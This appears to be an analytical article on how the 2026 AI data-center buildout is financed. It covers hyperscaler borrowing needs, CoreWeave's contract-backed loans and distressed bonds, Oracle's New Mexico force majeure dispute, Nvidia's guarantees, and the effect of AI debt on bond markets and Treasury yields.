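The growth that the companies need depends on whether the new revenue has to pay only the interest or the cost of building as well. AWS and Google Cloud together had revenue of about $307 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, and kept about 38% of it as operating profit. If new revenue is as profitable, and ignoring tax, the required growth is:

| Yearly cost to cover | Amount | Extra cloud revenue needed | Growth from the third-quarter pace |
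|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on $240 billion | $14 billion | $38 billion | 12% |
| The gap at planned 2026 spending | $79 billion | $210 billion | 68% |
| The gap if spending rises to $850 billion | $369 billion | $979 billion | 319% |

Cloud revenue was growing fast enough to pay the interest within months. AWS grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, and Google Cloud grew 103%. To pay for construction at the 2026 level without borrowing, the companies would need cloud revenue to grow about 30% a year for two years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expects AWS to grow 40% in each of the next two years. If that forecast is right and Google Cloud keeps up, the companies could soon fund that construction themselves.

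But they intend to spend more. Gerut cites a forecast that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Alphabet, Amazon and Meta increase theirs by the same percentage, their combined spending will reach about $850 billion in 2027. Cloud revenue would have to quadruple to close that gap by itself.

Advertising and online retail will help. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September, and Alphabet's grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If the three companies' combined cash flow grows 20%, it will reach $577 billion, $273 billion short of $850 billion. If they borrowed the full shortfall at 6%, their yearly interest, including interest on the first $240 billion, would be about $31 billion, or 5% of their operating cash flow. They could easily pay that, but lenders would have to provide more new money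 in 2027 than the $240 billion that made Alchemy reconsider its strategy.

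## Why did lenders worry first about CoreWeave and Oracle?

CoreWeave had an operating profit of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million in the third quarter of 2026. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could have paid a year's interest on $240 billion of debt with 3% of their operating cash flow. Oracle was in between. It had a large older software business and an investment-grade rating, but its debt was four times its cash, and one of its biggest projects was for OpenAI, which had no investment-grade rating.

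### How a neocloud borrows against a contract

A neocloud usually needs a customer before it can get a loan. Meta, for example, has committed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing through 2031 (Faisal 2026, *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*). To serve such a contract, CoreWeave sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows the money and owns the chips. The vehicle draws the loan in stages as it buys the chips. The customer's payments go into the vehicle's account and cover the loan's interest and principal first, and CoreWeave gets what is left.

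Lenders to the vehicle depend mainly on Meta to pay and on CoreWeave to keep the machines running. If CoreWeave fails, they can seize the chips. This arrangement let CoreWeave, which has a junk rating, borrow on investment-grade terms in December. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reported that the vehicle raised $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, with more than $10 billion of orders. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) put orders at more than $8 billion, which is still almost twice the size of the loan.

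An unsecured bond gives its holder a claim on the parent but not on any particular asset. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $750 million from lenders to a vehicle and $250 million from the parent's unsecured bonds. If the customer defaults and the chips sell for $800 million, the vehicle's lenders recover everything and the bondholders get the remaining $50 million, or 20 cents on the dollar. If the chips sell for $700 million, the lenders lose about 7% of their money and the bondholders get nothing from the sale.

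CoreWeave's bondholders have a further problem, because the parent guarantees most of the vehicles' loans. In the second case, the vehicle's lenders could demand the missing $50 million from the parent, which would leave less for the bondholders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read seven of these loan agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that the parent fully guaranteed five. One exception was the $8.5 billion loan from March, which relies on a contract reportedly with Meta. The balance sheet that CoreWeave (2026) published in August lists $35.1 billion of debt at the end of June. Of this, $31.4 billion was recourse debt, meaning that lenders can pursue the parent for it.

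A customer's trouble can therefore quickly affect CoreWeave, the parent company. The repayment schedule on one of the loans, which had about $2.5 billion outstanding in September, stays the same even if the customer shortens its contract or negotiates a lower price. Unless the lenders agree to a change, CoreWeave has to cover any shortfall from other sources.

### What 90 cents and 75 cents leave to be found

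CoreWeave's bondholders tried to limit how much debt could rank ahead of theirs. The contract for its unsecured notes due in 2032, signed in June, caps what each vehicle may borrow against its collateral, which is largely chips. The cap is 90% of the collateral's value if a material portion of the vehicle's contracts are with investment-grade customers, and 75% otherwise. Cape Fear Advisors reported these terms in October, along with the share of collateral value that lenders had agreed to advance in three loans. The table applies these percentages to $1 billion of collateral.

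| Terms | Lenders advance | CoreWeave must find |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for investment-grade customers | $900 million | $100 million |
| March loan, customer reportedly Meta (90%) | $900 million | $100 million |
| Cap for other customers | $750 million | $250 million |
| May loan (71.42%) | $714 million | $286 million |
| August loan (70%) | $700 million | $300 million |

The caps limit lenders to 90% or 75% of the cost of the chips a contract requires. That cost is less than the contract's value, because the customer's payments also have to cover electricity, rent and staff. If a $1 billion contract requires $600 million of chips, lenders can advance at most $540 million or $450 million, and CoreWeave has to find the other $60 million or $150 million. People sometimes describe the caps as 90 or 75 cents for each dollar of the contract, which overstates how much CoreWeave can borrow.

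The difference matters because OpenAI and Anthropic fall under the lower cap. OpenAI has its own clause, which limits loans against its contracts to $7 billion in total and raises the cap to 90% if it earns an investment-grade rating. A smaller agency, Kroll, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. Bankers for both developers were pressing the large agencies to rate the companies investment grade once they sold shares to the public. Such a rating would let CoreWeave borrow up to $150 million more for each $1 billion of chips, even if the chips and the contract stayed the same.

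Lenders to Nscale, another neocloud, used a similar scale. They let it borrow up to 90% of what it spent on chips for a Microsoft contract, at almost the same rate that CoreWeave paid in March.

CoreWeave pays the highest rate on the part that the secured loan doesn't cover. If it borrows $900 million through the secured loan at 7% and another $100 million at 15%, it pays 7.8% on average. If the secured loan provides only $750 million, at 9%, and CoreWeave borrows the other $250 million at 15%, the average is 10.5%. A customer's weak credit rating therefore raises the rate on the secured loan and also leaves CoreWeave with more to borrow at the higher rate.

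### Why the unsecured bonds yielded 15%

On October 13 all of CoreWeave's ordinary unsecured notes closed at their highest yields since they were issued. The next day the notes due in 2031 yielded 15.21% and those due in 2032 yielded 15.08%. Both yields were more than 1,000 basis points above Treasuries, the level at which investors usually call a bond distressed. At that yield, the 2032 notes, which had a 9.625% coupon and about six years left, would have been worth around 79 cents on the dollar four months after CoreWeave sold them.

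Lenders had accepted much lower rates in the spring. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported that the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% in June to pay for a data center that CoreWeave would use. Similar bonds had sold at 10% in November 2025. In June, investors charged less than 3 percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave itself than to finance the data center. By mid-October, CoreWeave's own bonds yielded about twice the 7% that the data center bonds had paid.

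Much of the worry comes from CoreWeave's accounts. The second-quarter figures are from the company, and the third-quarter figures are from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating result | −$49 million | $207 million |
| Interest | $640 million | $846 million |
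| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |

The gap between operating profit and interest narrowed slightly, from $689 million to $639 million. But much of the new debt was added during the third quarter, so the interest figure did not yet include its full quarterly cost. At June's average interest rate of 8.41%, $46.9 billion of debt costs about $985 million a quarter.

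CoreWeave's defenders prefer adjusted earnings, which exclude depreciation. By that measure the company earned $1.51 billion in the second quarter, 2.4 times its interest. Because depreciation uses no cash, this is a fair reply to the claim that CoreWeave couldn't pay its interest, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that it couldn't repay the principal. CoreWeave recorded $1.39 billion of depreciation that quarter because its chips were losing value, and it has to repay the debt before they are worth little. Its debt in June was also almost six times its annualized second-quarter adjusted earnings, compared with a reported 1.8 times for the largest cloud companies.

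CoreWeave also earned much less per dollar of revenue than its larger competitors. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, compared companies' filings for the second quarter and found that Amazon's cloud business kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit and Google's kept 36 cents, while CoreWeave lost 2 cents. In the third quarter CoreWeave kept about 6 cents, still far too little to pay for its debt. It also rents many of its buildings, and at the end of June it owed $16.3 billion on operating leases in addition to its debt.

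Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. The average had dropped from 9.49% to 8.41% in six months as the company repaid some very expensive loans, but new borrowing was getting more expensive. The margin over the benchmark on loans with the parent's guarantee rose from 4.5 percentage points in May to 5.5 in August. Even the loans that relied on Meta cost more, at 3 points in December compared with 2.25 in March.

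### Could CoreWeave manage without unsecured bonds?

CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts on November 10 that the parent company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". That was sensible with yields at 15%, but it meant giving up the company's largest source of money. Unsecured notes and convertible notes accounted for $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in CoreWeave's debt in the first nine months of the year.

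CoreWeave planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026. If lenders covered 70% of $38 billion, the company would have to find the other $11.4 billion. It expected customers to provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, which would cover much of that amount.

Prepayments carry no default risk for CoreWeave's lenders at first, but they bring forward money that would otherwise have arrived later. A customer that pays for three years in advance pays nothing in the second and third years, when CoreWeave's loans will be due. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, described customers as the company's key lender. They advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's total cash flow from operations. Without that money, its operations would have used more cash than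 they brought in, even before it bought chips.

In September CoreWeave owed $10.97 billion of principal due in 2027, up from $6.18 billion three months earlier. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of this was not in loans repaid from customer contracts, so the parent company would have to find $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion from other sources.

CoreWeave's third-quarter results gave shareholders some comfort. According to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), the company beat revenue forecasts and raised its own for the year. Its shares, which had fallen more than 40% in October, rose more than 7% in after-hours trading. Bondholders did not seem reassured. At the end of November, *CoreWeave nimmt günstigen 4 Milliarden-Kredit auf* (2026) put the yield on CoreWeave's bonds at 16%, and Faisal put it at 18%. One possible reason is that borrowing through vehicles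 helps the company grow but puts more lenders ahead of its bondholders.

Selling shares does help bondholders, because shareholders are last in line. On December 7 CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new capital, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, broke down as follows:

- $4.35 billion was the loan against Meta's contract;
- $3 billion came from selling a package of securities to Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a $6 billion customer;
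- more than $1.5 billion was a prepayment from a new customer;
- about $650 million came from selling shares on the market.

Less than half of the total was therefore ordinary debt. The company could still raise money two months after its bonds became distressed, but it had to give up part of its ownership.

### Oracle's debt and its New Mexico data center

Oracle owed $125 billion to $130 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as CoreWeave. It was spending more on construction than its operations brought in, so it needed outside money to keep building. An extra percentage point of interest on all its debt would eventually cost about $1.3 billion a year. Oracle could probably afford that, since the increase would come gradually while existing bonds kept their old coupons.

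Oracle's Baa2 credit rating was a pressing concern for lenders because two one-notch downgrades would turn its bonds into junk. Lenders had to worry about a fall in the bonds' price long before they had any reason to expect a default.

The price of Oracle's credit default swaps shows how these worries grew. Axios reported that it reached a then-record 212 basis points in July, as traders considered whether cheap Chinese AI models would make computing capacity less profitable. By mid-October it was nearly 300.

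Between those dates, Oracle gave lenders a more specific reason to worry. News broke on September 24 that it had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a large data center in New Mexico, because of possible delays in securing electricity. Force majeure is a legal term for events beyond a company's control that excuse it from a duty or give it more time. Companies often use these notices to get out of contracts. Oracle's shares fell about 4% after the news.

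Oracle was trying to delay a rent increase on a data centre. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Oracle could not terminate the lease under any circumstances and was responsible for the project's debt costs. The force majeure notice would extend the lower rent meant for the construction stage, so the higher rent would start later but last as long as planned.

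Blue Owl, whose subsidiary is developing the site, had about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9% a year on that money during construction and expects around 11% afterwards. If the opening slipped from 2028 to 2029, Blue Owl would receive roughly $60 million less in the year of the delay. That loss is modest relative to its investment, and Blue Owl would bear it before the project's lenders lost anything.

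The same source said that the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power. A company that has promised to find electricity may struggle to argue that a shortage was beyond its control, so a long delay could make the dispute harder to settle. Both sides played down the dispute in public. Oracle said that the project remained on schedule, and Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reported Oracle's assurance that the notice did not mean it was leaving the project. Blue Owl said that the financial commitments had not changed.

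*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning* (Prior, 2026) says that OpenAI is the intended customer for the 2.45-gigawatt campus. It puts Oracle's contract backlog at $664 billion and suggests that the delay threatens it. That seems exaggerated, since the notice concerns a single site. But the arrangement does show why Oracle's lenders care about electricity. Oracle has to pay rent and debt costs on a fixed schedule, while OpenAI's payments for computing can hardly begin before the computers have power. Oracle was trying to delay the higher rent so that it would come due closer to the time OpenAI starts paying.

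### Nvidia's $164.5 billion of support

By the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers. Parekh takes the figure from the technology publication The Information. The commitments include promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies.

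An investment of $250 million in a neocloud's shares can cover the part of a $1 billion chip purchase that lenders won't finance under the 75% cap. A rent guarantee makes the building easier to finance, because the landlord's lenders can rely on Nvidia for the rent if the neocloud stops paying. Promises to buy capacity give the neocloud income that doesn't depend on finding other customers.

Nvidia's chips are so profitable that it has a reason to support borrowers whom a bank would turn down. At its gross margin of 75%, it keeps $750 million from a $1 billion sale after the cost of making the chips. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that filling the gap left by the 75% cap would take a third of that margin, compared with 13% under the 90% cap. Even if Nvidia invested $250 million in the neocloud and lost it all, it would still have made $500 million on the chips.

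Guarantees are riskier because they can cost Nvidia more than it earned from the sale. Nvidia is also likely to have to pay on them when its own sales are falling, as with its support for the value of used chips. Companies other than hyperscalers, most of them neoclouds, accounted for about $40 billion, or 45%, of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that "risk is limited", because Nvidia could send the chips to other customers and its commitments would not all come due at once. Both points hold if one badly run neocloud fails while others are short of chips, but they are less convincing if demand for computing falls everywhere, because Nvidia would have few other customers and many tenants would default at the same time.

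Nvidia could probably survive even that. The $164.5 billion equals about two and a half quarters of gross profit from its data center business at the July pace. If it lost all its customers except the hyperscalers, it would need about four and a half quarters of the remaining gross profit to cover the full amount. That calculation ignores its operating costs and whatever it could recover from the capacity or buildings it had paid for.

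Smaller neoclouds relied on Nvidia most in October. After Firmus withdrew its share listing, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in it. Nvidia had already agreed in June to back Firmus's purchase of an estimated $15 billion of servers. Huang said that CoreWeave, by contrast, would not need another guarantee. Nvidia also began offering neoclouds credit support for shorter periods in return for a smaller share of their revenue.

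### Is demand for computing the problem?

Optimists could reply that only CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were in trouble. Lenders kept making loans backed by collateral and a strong customer's contract, and more investors could buy into them. The law firm Kirkland (2026) described CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan in May as the first of its kind that banks had sold publicly, so investors could trade it afterwards. By December, demand for the loan against Meta's contract was strong enough to lower its margin by a quarter of a percentage point.

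CoreWeave also had plenty of customers, and its backlog of contracts grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in the third quarter. The value of that backlog depends on the customers' ability to pay. The prepayments are better evidence of demand, since customers rarely pay billions of dollars in advance for something they can easily get elsewhere. Oracle's reported difficulty was a lack of electricity, which is not evidence of weak demand for AI. A portfolio manager at AllianceBernstein called higher rates "an effective tax on marginal borrowers", meaning everyone in AI except high-quality hyperscalers. On this view, weak borrowers can fail while the industry grows, because stronger companies will take over their customers.

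However, the secured loans are only limited evidence of confidence in CoreWeave, because investors who lent against Meta's contract were mostly judging Meta's ability to pay. They did not need to believe that CoreWeave could fill its data centers with other customers, or that smaller AI companies would be able to pay.

Demand for neoclouds can also weaken while demand for AI stays strong. Hyperscalers rent from them partly because their own buildings take a long time to finish. In April 2023, for example, Amazon wanted power for two campuses in Mississippi within about 20 months, when large transformers could take up to 48 months to arrive. A neocloud with a finished building can charge for the time it saves. The hyperscaler may no longer need the neocloud once its own data center opens.

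Some of CoreWeave's lenders are exposed to that risk. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, found that the $2.6 billion loan from August lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it last about three years on average. If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal amounts, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. It would then have to renew the contracts or rent three-year-old chips to other customers at the going rate.

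## Who will buy the next bonds, and at what cost to other borrowers?

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could need more than $270 billion of outside money in 2027, even if their operating cash flow grows by a fifth. Few lenders doubt that these companies can repay, but a fund can reach the limit of what it will lend to one borrower, even one it trusts. Money it lends to Amazon is also not available for a drug company or the US government.

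### Why a fund may refuse a sound borrower's bond

Insurers and pension funds are the main buyers of long bonds because they owe money decades from now. A pension fund that must pay retirees in the 2050s can buy a 30-year bond today and pay them with the principal when the bond matures. These investors tend to be cautious, according to Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at the investment firm DoubleLine, whom 华尔街见闻 quotes.

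Index funds copy a published list of bonds and hold each borrower's bonds in proportion to its debt. If Amazon's share of the list grows, they have to buy more Amazon bonds. Unless savers add money, the funds have to sell a little of everything else to pay for them. Active managers can choose whether to buy, within limits that they or their clients set.

BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that many institutions cap how much debt they hold from any one company. Suppose a $10 billion fund can put at most 2% of its money into a single borrower and already owns $190 million of Amazon's bonds. It can buy only $10 million more, however good the terms. To buy $100 million of a new Amazon issue, it must first sell $90 million of its older Amazon bonds.

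When Amazon sold bonds in July 2026, investors made room for them by selling hyperscaler bonds they already owned, according to John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson. Amazon raised the money, but some of the buyers were selling its existing debt at the same time.

Many institutions also limit duration, which is roughly the percentage a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Duration is about 13 for a 30-year bond with a 6.7% coupon and about 4 for a five-year bond. A fund with an average duration of 6.9 and a limit of 7 can't put 5% of its money into the 30-year bonds, because its average would rise to about 7.2.

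Investors who own a lot of technology shares might also not want the same companies' bonds, according to both Lloyd and Amanda Lynam, chief credit strategist at Goldman Sachs Research. A pension fund with large holdings of Alphabet and Amazon shares would already lose money if AI disappointed, and the companies' bonds would probably lose value at the same time.

Foreign investors who buy dollar bonds must also accept the risk of a falling dollar or pay to hedge it. The hyperscalers have made it easier for these investors to lend to them by borrowing in other currencies. Brill puts Amazon's 2026 bond sales at $63 billion in dollars and the equivalent of about $36 billion in foreign currencies, and Alphabet's at $45 billion and about $35 billion.

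Some of these foreign bonds have unusually long terms. In February, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in British pounds, according to Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, a commentary from the fund manager PIMCO. Karoui thinks the companies are borrowing in other currencies largely because American investors already hold so much of their debt.

### How much room is left?

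Hyperscalers made up 4.8% of the main index of dollar investment-grade bonds in early August, and 1.2% of the equivalent euro index, according to Karoui's *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026). AI debt made up a much larger share of new investment-grade bonds, about 18% in the first half of 2026, up from about 7% in 2025 and 1% in 2024, according to Huxiu. Its share of new bonds of 15 years or more was 42%.

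The index share is low because the index includes bonds sold over many years. An investor who wants to match that share therefore already has plenty of AI debt, and would end up well above the index share if AI companies' bonds made up 18% of the new bonds the investor bought this year.

Karoui tested whether dollar investors were becoming less willing to buy this debt by comparing Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds with their euro bonds of similar duration. A company's dollar and euro bonds carry the same risk that it will fail, so worries about the company should affect both. From March to early August, the euro bonds did better, most likely because of the volume of dollar debt. Hyperscalers had added nearly $120 billion to the dollar index that year, compared with about €22 billion to the euro index.

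In July Goldman Sachs estimated that the hyperscalers could in theory borrow about $510 billion more before their debt reached the level of the large US banks' debt, Huxiu reports. The comparison is reasonable because investors already hold that much debt from the banks, but it doesn't show what yield they would want on another $510 billion from the hyperscalers.

The room may or may not be enough. It is less than 9% of the $5.8 trillion that Huxiu expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend on AI in their 2025 to 2030 financial years, but they will pay for much of that with their own cash. Brill expects their free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If he is right, their combined shortfall for 2027 and 2028 will be less than $400 billion, which is within the available room. Goldman's own forecast, which the news agency AFP reported in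 The Straits Times, is for $1.2 trillion of AI borrowing in 2027. That would exceed the room, but it also includes weaker companies and other kinds of debt.

American investors were still buying. *Hyperscaler credit* (2026), by BNY, a bank which holds assets for other investors, found that insurers had added $18 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 and asset managers $12 billion, while foreign investors had reduced their holdings by about $1 billion. BNY's data cover only part of the market, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

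BNY also counts more than $8 trillion in money market funds as a possible source of demand. These funds hold very short-term debt, so they can't buy 30-year bonds. Savers would have to withdraw their money and accept the risk of a large loss if yields rose.

### Shorter loans and more insurance

When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July, the five-year bonds drew about 20% more orders than the 30-year ones. Entina said that lending for 30 years usually requires a very stable company and a clear return on its investment, and AI's long-term profits were still in doubt. DoubleLine preferred risks that would be resolved sooner. Pramod Atluri, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, also favored shorter bonds, because technology was changing too fast to predict the industry ten years ahead.

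These investors did not expect Amazon to miss a payment soon. The hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs had stayed steady while their bonds of ten years or more were among the worst performers in the investment-grade market. Short-term Treasuries also paid enough to reduce investors' need to lend for long periods.

If more investors take this view, the companies will have to sell bonds more often. A company that borrows $50 billion a year through five-year bonds must repay $50 billion every year from the sixth year on. If it has no spare cash, it will have to sell $50 billion of new bonds each year just to repay the old ones. With 30-year bonds, those repayments wouldn't start until the 2050s.

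Other investors bought protection against default. According to Huxiu, credit default swaps outstanding reached a record $12.5 billion in the second quarter, six times the amount a year earlier, with the largest amounts on Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet. JPMorgan began selling a single contract that covers five cloud companies.

Some of these buyers wanted to lend more. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that banks buy swaps to stay under their limits for a single borrower. A bank with a $2 billion limit for Oracle can lend it $2.5 billion if somebody else insures $500 million. But the price of protection on most hyperscalers had risen even more than their bond spreads, so using swaps to stay under the limits was becoming expensive.

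Torsten Slok of Apollo thought the higher swap prices reflected lenders' view of the companies. In September he pointed out that swaps on banks had stayed steady, *Chief Investment Officer* reports. That rules out a general fear of default, but lenders may also be insuring hyperscaler debt because they own too much of it, even if they trust the companies. That would give them no reason to insure bank bonds.

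### Brill's case for waiting

Matt Brill, the Invesco manager who argued in November that credit might determine the pace of AI, was optimistic about the hyperscalers' finances but still held back some of his money. Their debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization had grown by $323 billion. He expected those earnings to grow 30% a year and more than double from 2026 to 2029.

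The added debt equals 1.1 times the added earnings, well below the reported leverage of 1.8. Brill's comparison fairly answers people who look only at the growth in debt, but the earnings he uses leave out depreciation, which matters a lot for a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

Brill's cash flow forecast is also more optimistic than the rough calculation of a $273 billion shortfall for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2027. He assumes that spending will grow more slowly after 2027, but Amazon and Alphabet have so far announced only increases.

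Brill thinks AI debt could offer a "generational opportunity" to lenders, but he expects better prices later because so much building still needs financing. Invesco is therefore keeping cash to buy cheaper bonds. In September, John Queen of Capital Group also expected that bonds that looked like a good deal then would be a better one later, because he doubted that wider spreads would slow the borrowing.

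Buyers have a financial reason to wait if spreads are likely to widen. A buyer who holds Treasuries for six months before buying a 30-year bond with a spread of 130 basis points gives up about 0.65 percentage points of extra interest, but still comes out ahead if the spread widens by more than about 5 basis points in that time.

Investors who wait for lower prices can also help bring them about, because if enough of them hold back, the borrower has to offer a higher yield. These investors return once bonds are cheap enough, which limits how bad a sale can get and makes it unlikely that Alphabet or Amazon would be shut out of the market completely. A weaker company may not be able to afford the yield at which they return.

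Brill reports that investors had begun to ask for faster repayment of principal, stronger leases and more collateral, in addition to yield. They also preferred finished data centers to those still under construction. A hyperscaler can often satisfy such lenders by promising to pay rent, but a small developer may have little to offer.

### Who would buy in a selloff?

Investors usually sell their bonds to dealers, which are banks that buy bonds and resell them to other investors. Dealers often build up a stock of bonds when companies are selling many new ones, but BNY found that in 2026 they were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned and borrowed the difference from other investors.

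BNY's two possible explanations are that dealers lacked room on their balance sheets or that they expected more new bonds and chose to hold few in the meantime. The short positions could even help at the start of a selloff, because dealers would have to buy bonds to return the ones they had borrowed. But the figures combine all corporate bonds, and a dealer that has shorted drug companies' bonds has no need to buy Oracle's.

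A growing number of trades were also failing because one side did not deliver or receive the bonds on time. BNY thought this could be an early sign that dealers were struggling to handle large trades. It saw no immediate cause for alarm, since the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was still narrow.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds. It bought only about $14 billion, but many people credit the announcement with calming the market. BNY thought the Fed was unlikely to do this again under its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, and that he might see a fall in hyperscaler bond prices as useful discipline. Without the Fed, investors with bonds to sell would depend on buyers like Brill, who intend to pay less.

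### Other companies borrowed for shorter periods

Other companies can still sell bonds despite heavy AI borrowing. Drug makers and insurers could borrow easily in September. But many companies avoided long bonds. Karoui calculates that 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of the new dollar investment-grade supply from companies other than hyperscalers by late May, the lowest share since the pandemic.

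BNY attributes this partly to the higher yields on long Treasuries. Other companies need less money, so they can wait or borrow for ten years instead. Hyperscalers' bonds have therefore replaced some of the long bonds that insurers would otherwise have bought from utilities or manufacturers. The other companies bear a cost even if their spreads stay low, because they will have to refinance sooner, possibly at higher yields.

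### Do AI bonds raise the government's borrowing costs?

Mark Malek claimed in October that an investor who buys a Microsoft bond instead of a Treasury forces the US government to pay more to borrow. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) describes a more detailed version of this argument, which Ed Yardeni made in August. So much corporate borrowing would normally widen the spread between corporate and Treasury yields. Because buyers accepted a narrow spread, Yardeni argued, Treasury yields had to rise until investors were willing to hold both kinds of debt. He added that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year.

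Spreads were narrow across the corporate market as a whole, but by August hyperscalers were already paying noticeably more than other companies. MSCI thinks wider spreads weaken the direct competition with Treasuries. A bond that pays 20 basis points more than a Treasury may appeal to someone who wants almost no risk, but one that pays 145 more attracts a different kind of buyer. MSCI still thinks the amount of AI debt could push up all yields.

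*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by the Dallas Fed economists De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, offers a better version of the argument. Investors can hold only so much duration before they want a higher yield to hold more, and both Treasuries and long corporate bonds use up that capacity. For example, $30 billion of 30-year bonds at 6.7% carries about as much duration risk as $50 billion of 10-year Treasuries at 5.3%. In February the economists estimated that $300 billion of AI bonds could add as much duration in 2026 as $360 billion of 10-year bonds, about an eighth of what the Treasury's own borrowing would add.

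AI companies also add duration in ways that bond sales don't show:

- Private credit funds usually lend at a rate that changes with the market. A data center operator that wants a fixed cost can sign an interest rate swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the changing one. Other investors then have to bear the risk on the fixed rate. The economists estimated that such swaps added the equivalent of about $50 billion of 10-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.
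- Banks often sell fixed-rate bonds and use swaps to turn their own payments into changing ones, which takes duration back out of the market. Hyperscalers keep the fixed rate. If a hyperscaler's bond replaces a bank's bond of the same size, investors hold no more corporate debt than before but bear more duration risk.

By June, Ramaswamy estimated that AI debt supplied roughly 15% as much duration as Treasury issuance did. This suggests that AI debt very likely has some effect on government yields, but that the government's own borrowing matters much more. The US budget deficit was heading for $2 trillion, and *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) cites a Financial Times chart showing that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

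### Why the 10-year yield rose and fell

Between February 27, just before the war with Iran began, and late May, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 51 basis points. Using a model from researchers at the San Francisco Fed, Karoui attributed about 38 basis points of the increase to expectations that the Federal Reserve would keep short-term rates higher, and 13 to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

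A large supply of long bonds should mainly raise the term premium. Even if AI debt had caused the entire increase in the term premium, it would explain only a quarter of the rise in the yield, and deficits probably caused some of that increase. The war is a simpler explanation for most of the rise in the yield, since expensive oil raises inflation and gives the Fed a reason to keep rates high.

The yield reached 5.34% around the start of October and peaked at about 5.37% on October 7, before falling to roughly 4.93% on October 30. The timing of AI borrowing does not fit these moves well. Global AI debt sales had reportedly fallen by 80% between June and September, just before the peak. This mismatch is not conclusive, because investors also respond to borrowing they expect. But expectations of AI borrowing probably didn't change enough in three weeks to explain a drop of 44 basis points.

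At the start of October, strategists at the bank ING estimated how much each cause had contributed to the recent rise in long-term yields. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that they considered inflation and deficits the main causes and attributed about 20% of the rise to AI. Only a quarter of that 20% came from AI debt. Most of the rest came from investors' expectation that AI would make the economy more productive. For a rise of 100 basis points, the split would be:

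| Cause | Approximate contribution, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Inflation, deficits and other causes | 80 |
| Expected productivity gains from AI | 14 |
| AI debt | 5 |

Expected productivity gains can raise bond yields before the gains show up in economic data. Companies that expect higher returns want to invest more now, and people who expect higher incomes have less reason to save. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports a similar view from Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank. Jonathan Hill of Barclays saw support for it in real yields (yields minus expected inflation), which had risen by June while expected inflation had changed little. Heavy government borrowing could produce the same pattern, however, so the pattern doesn't show whether AI or deficits caused the rise.

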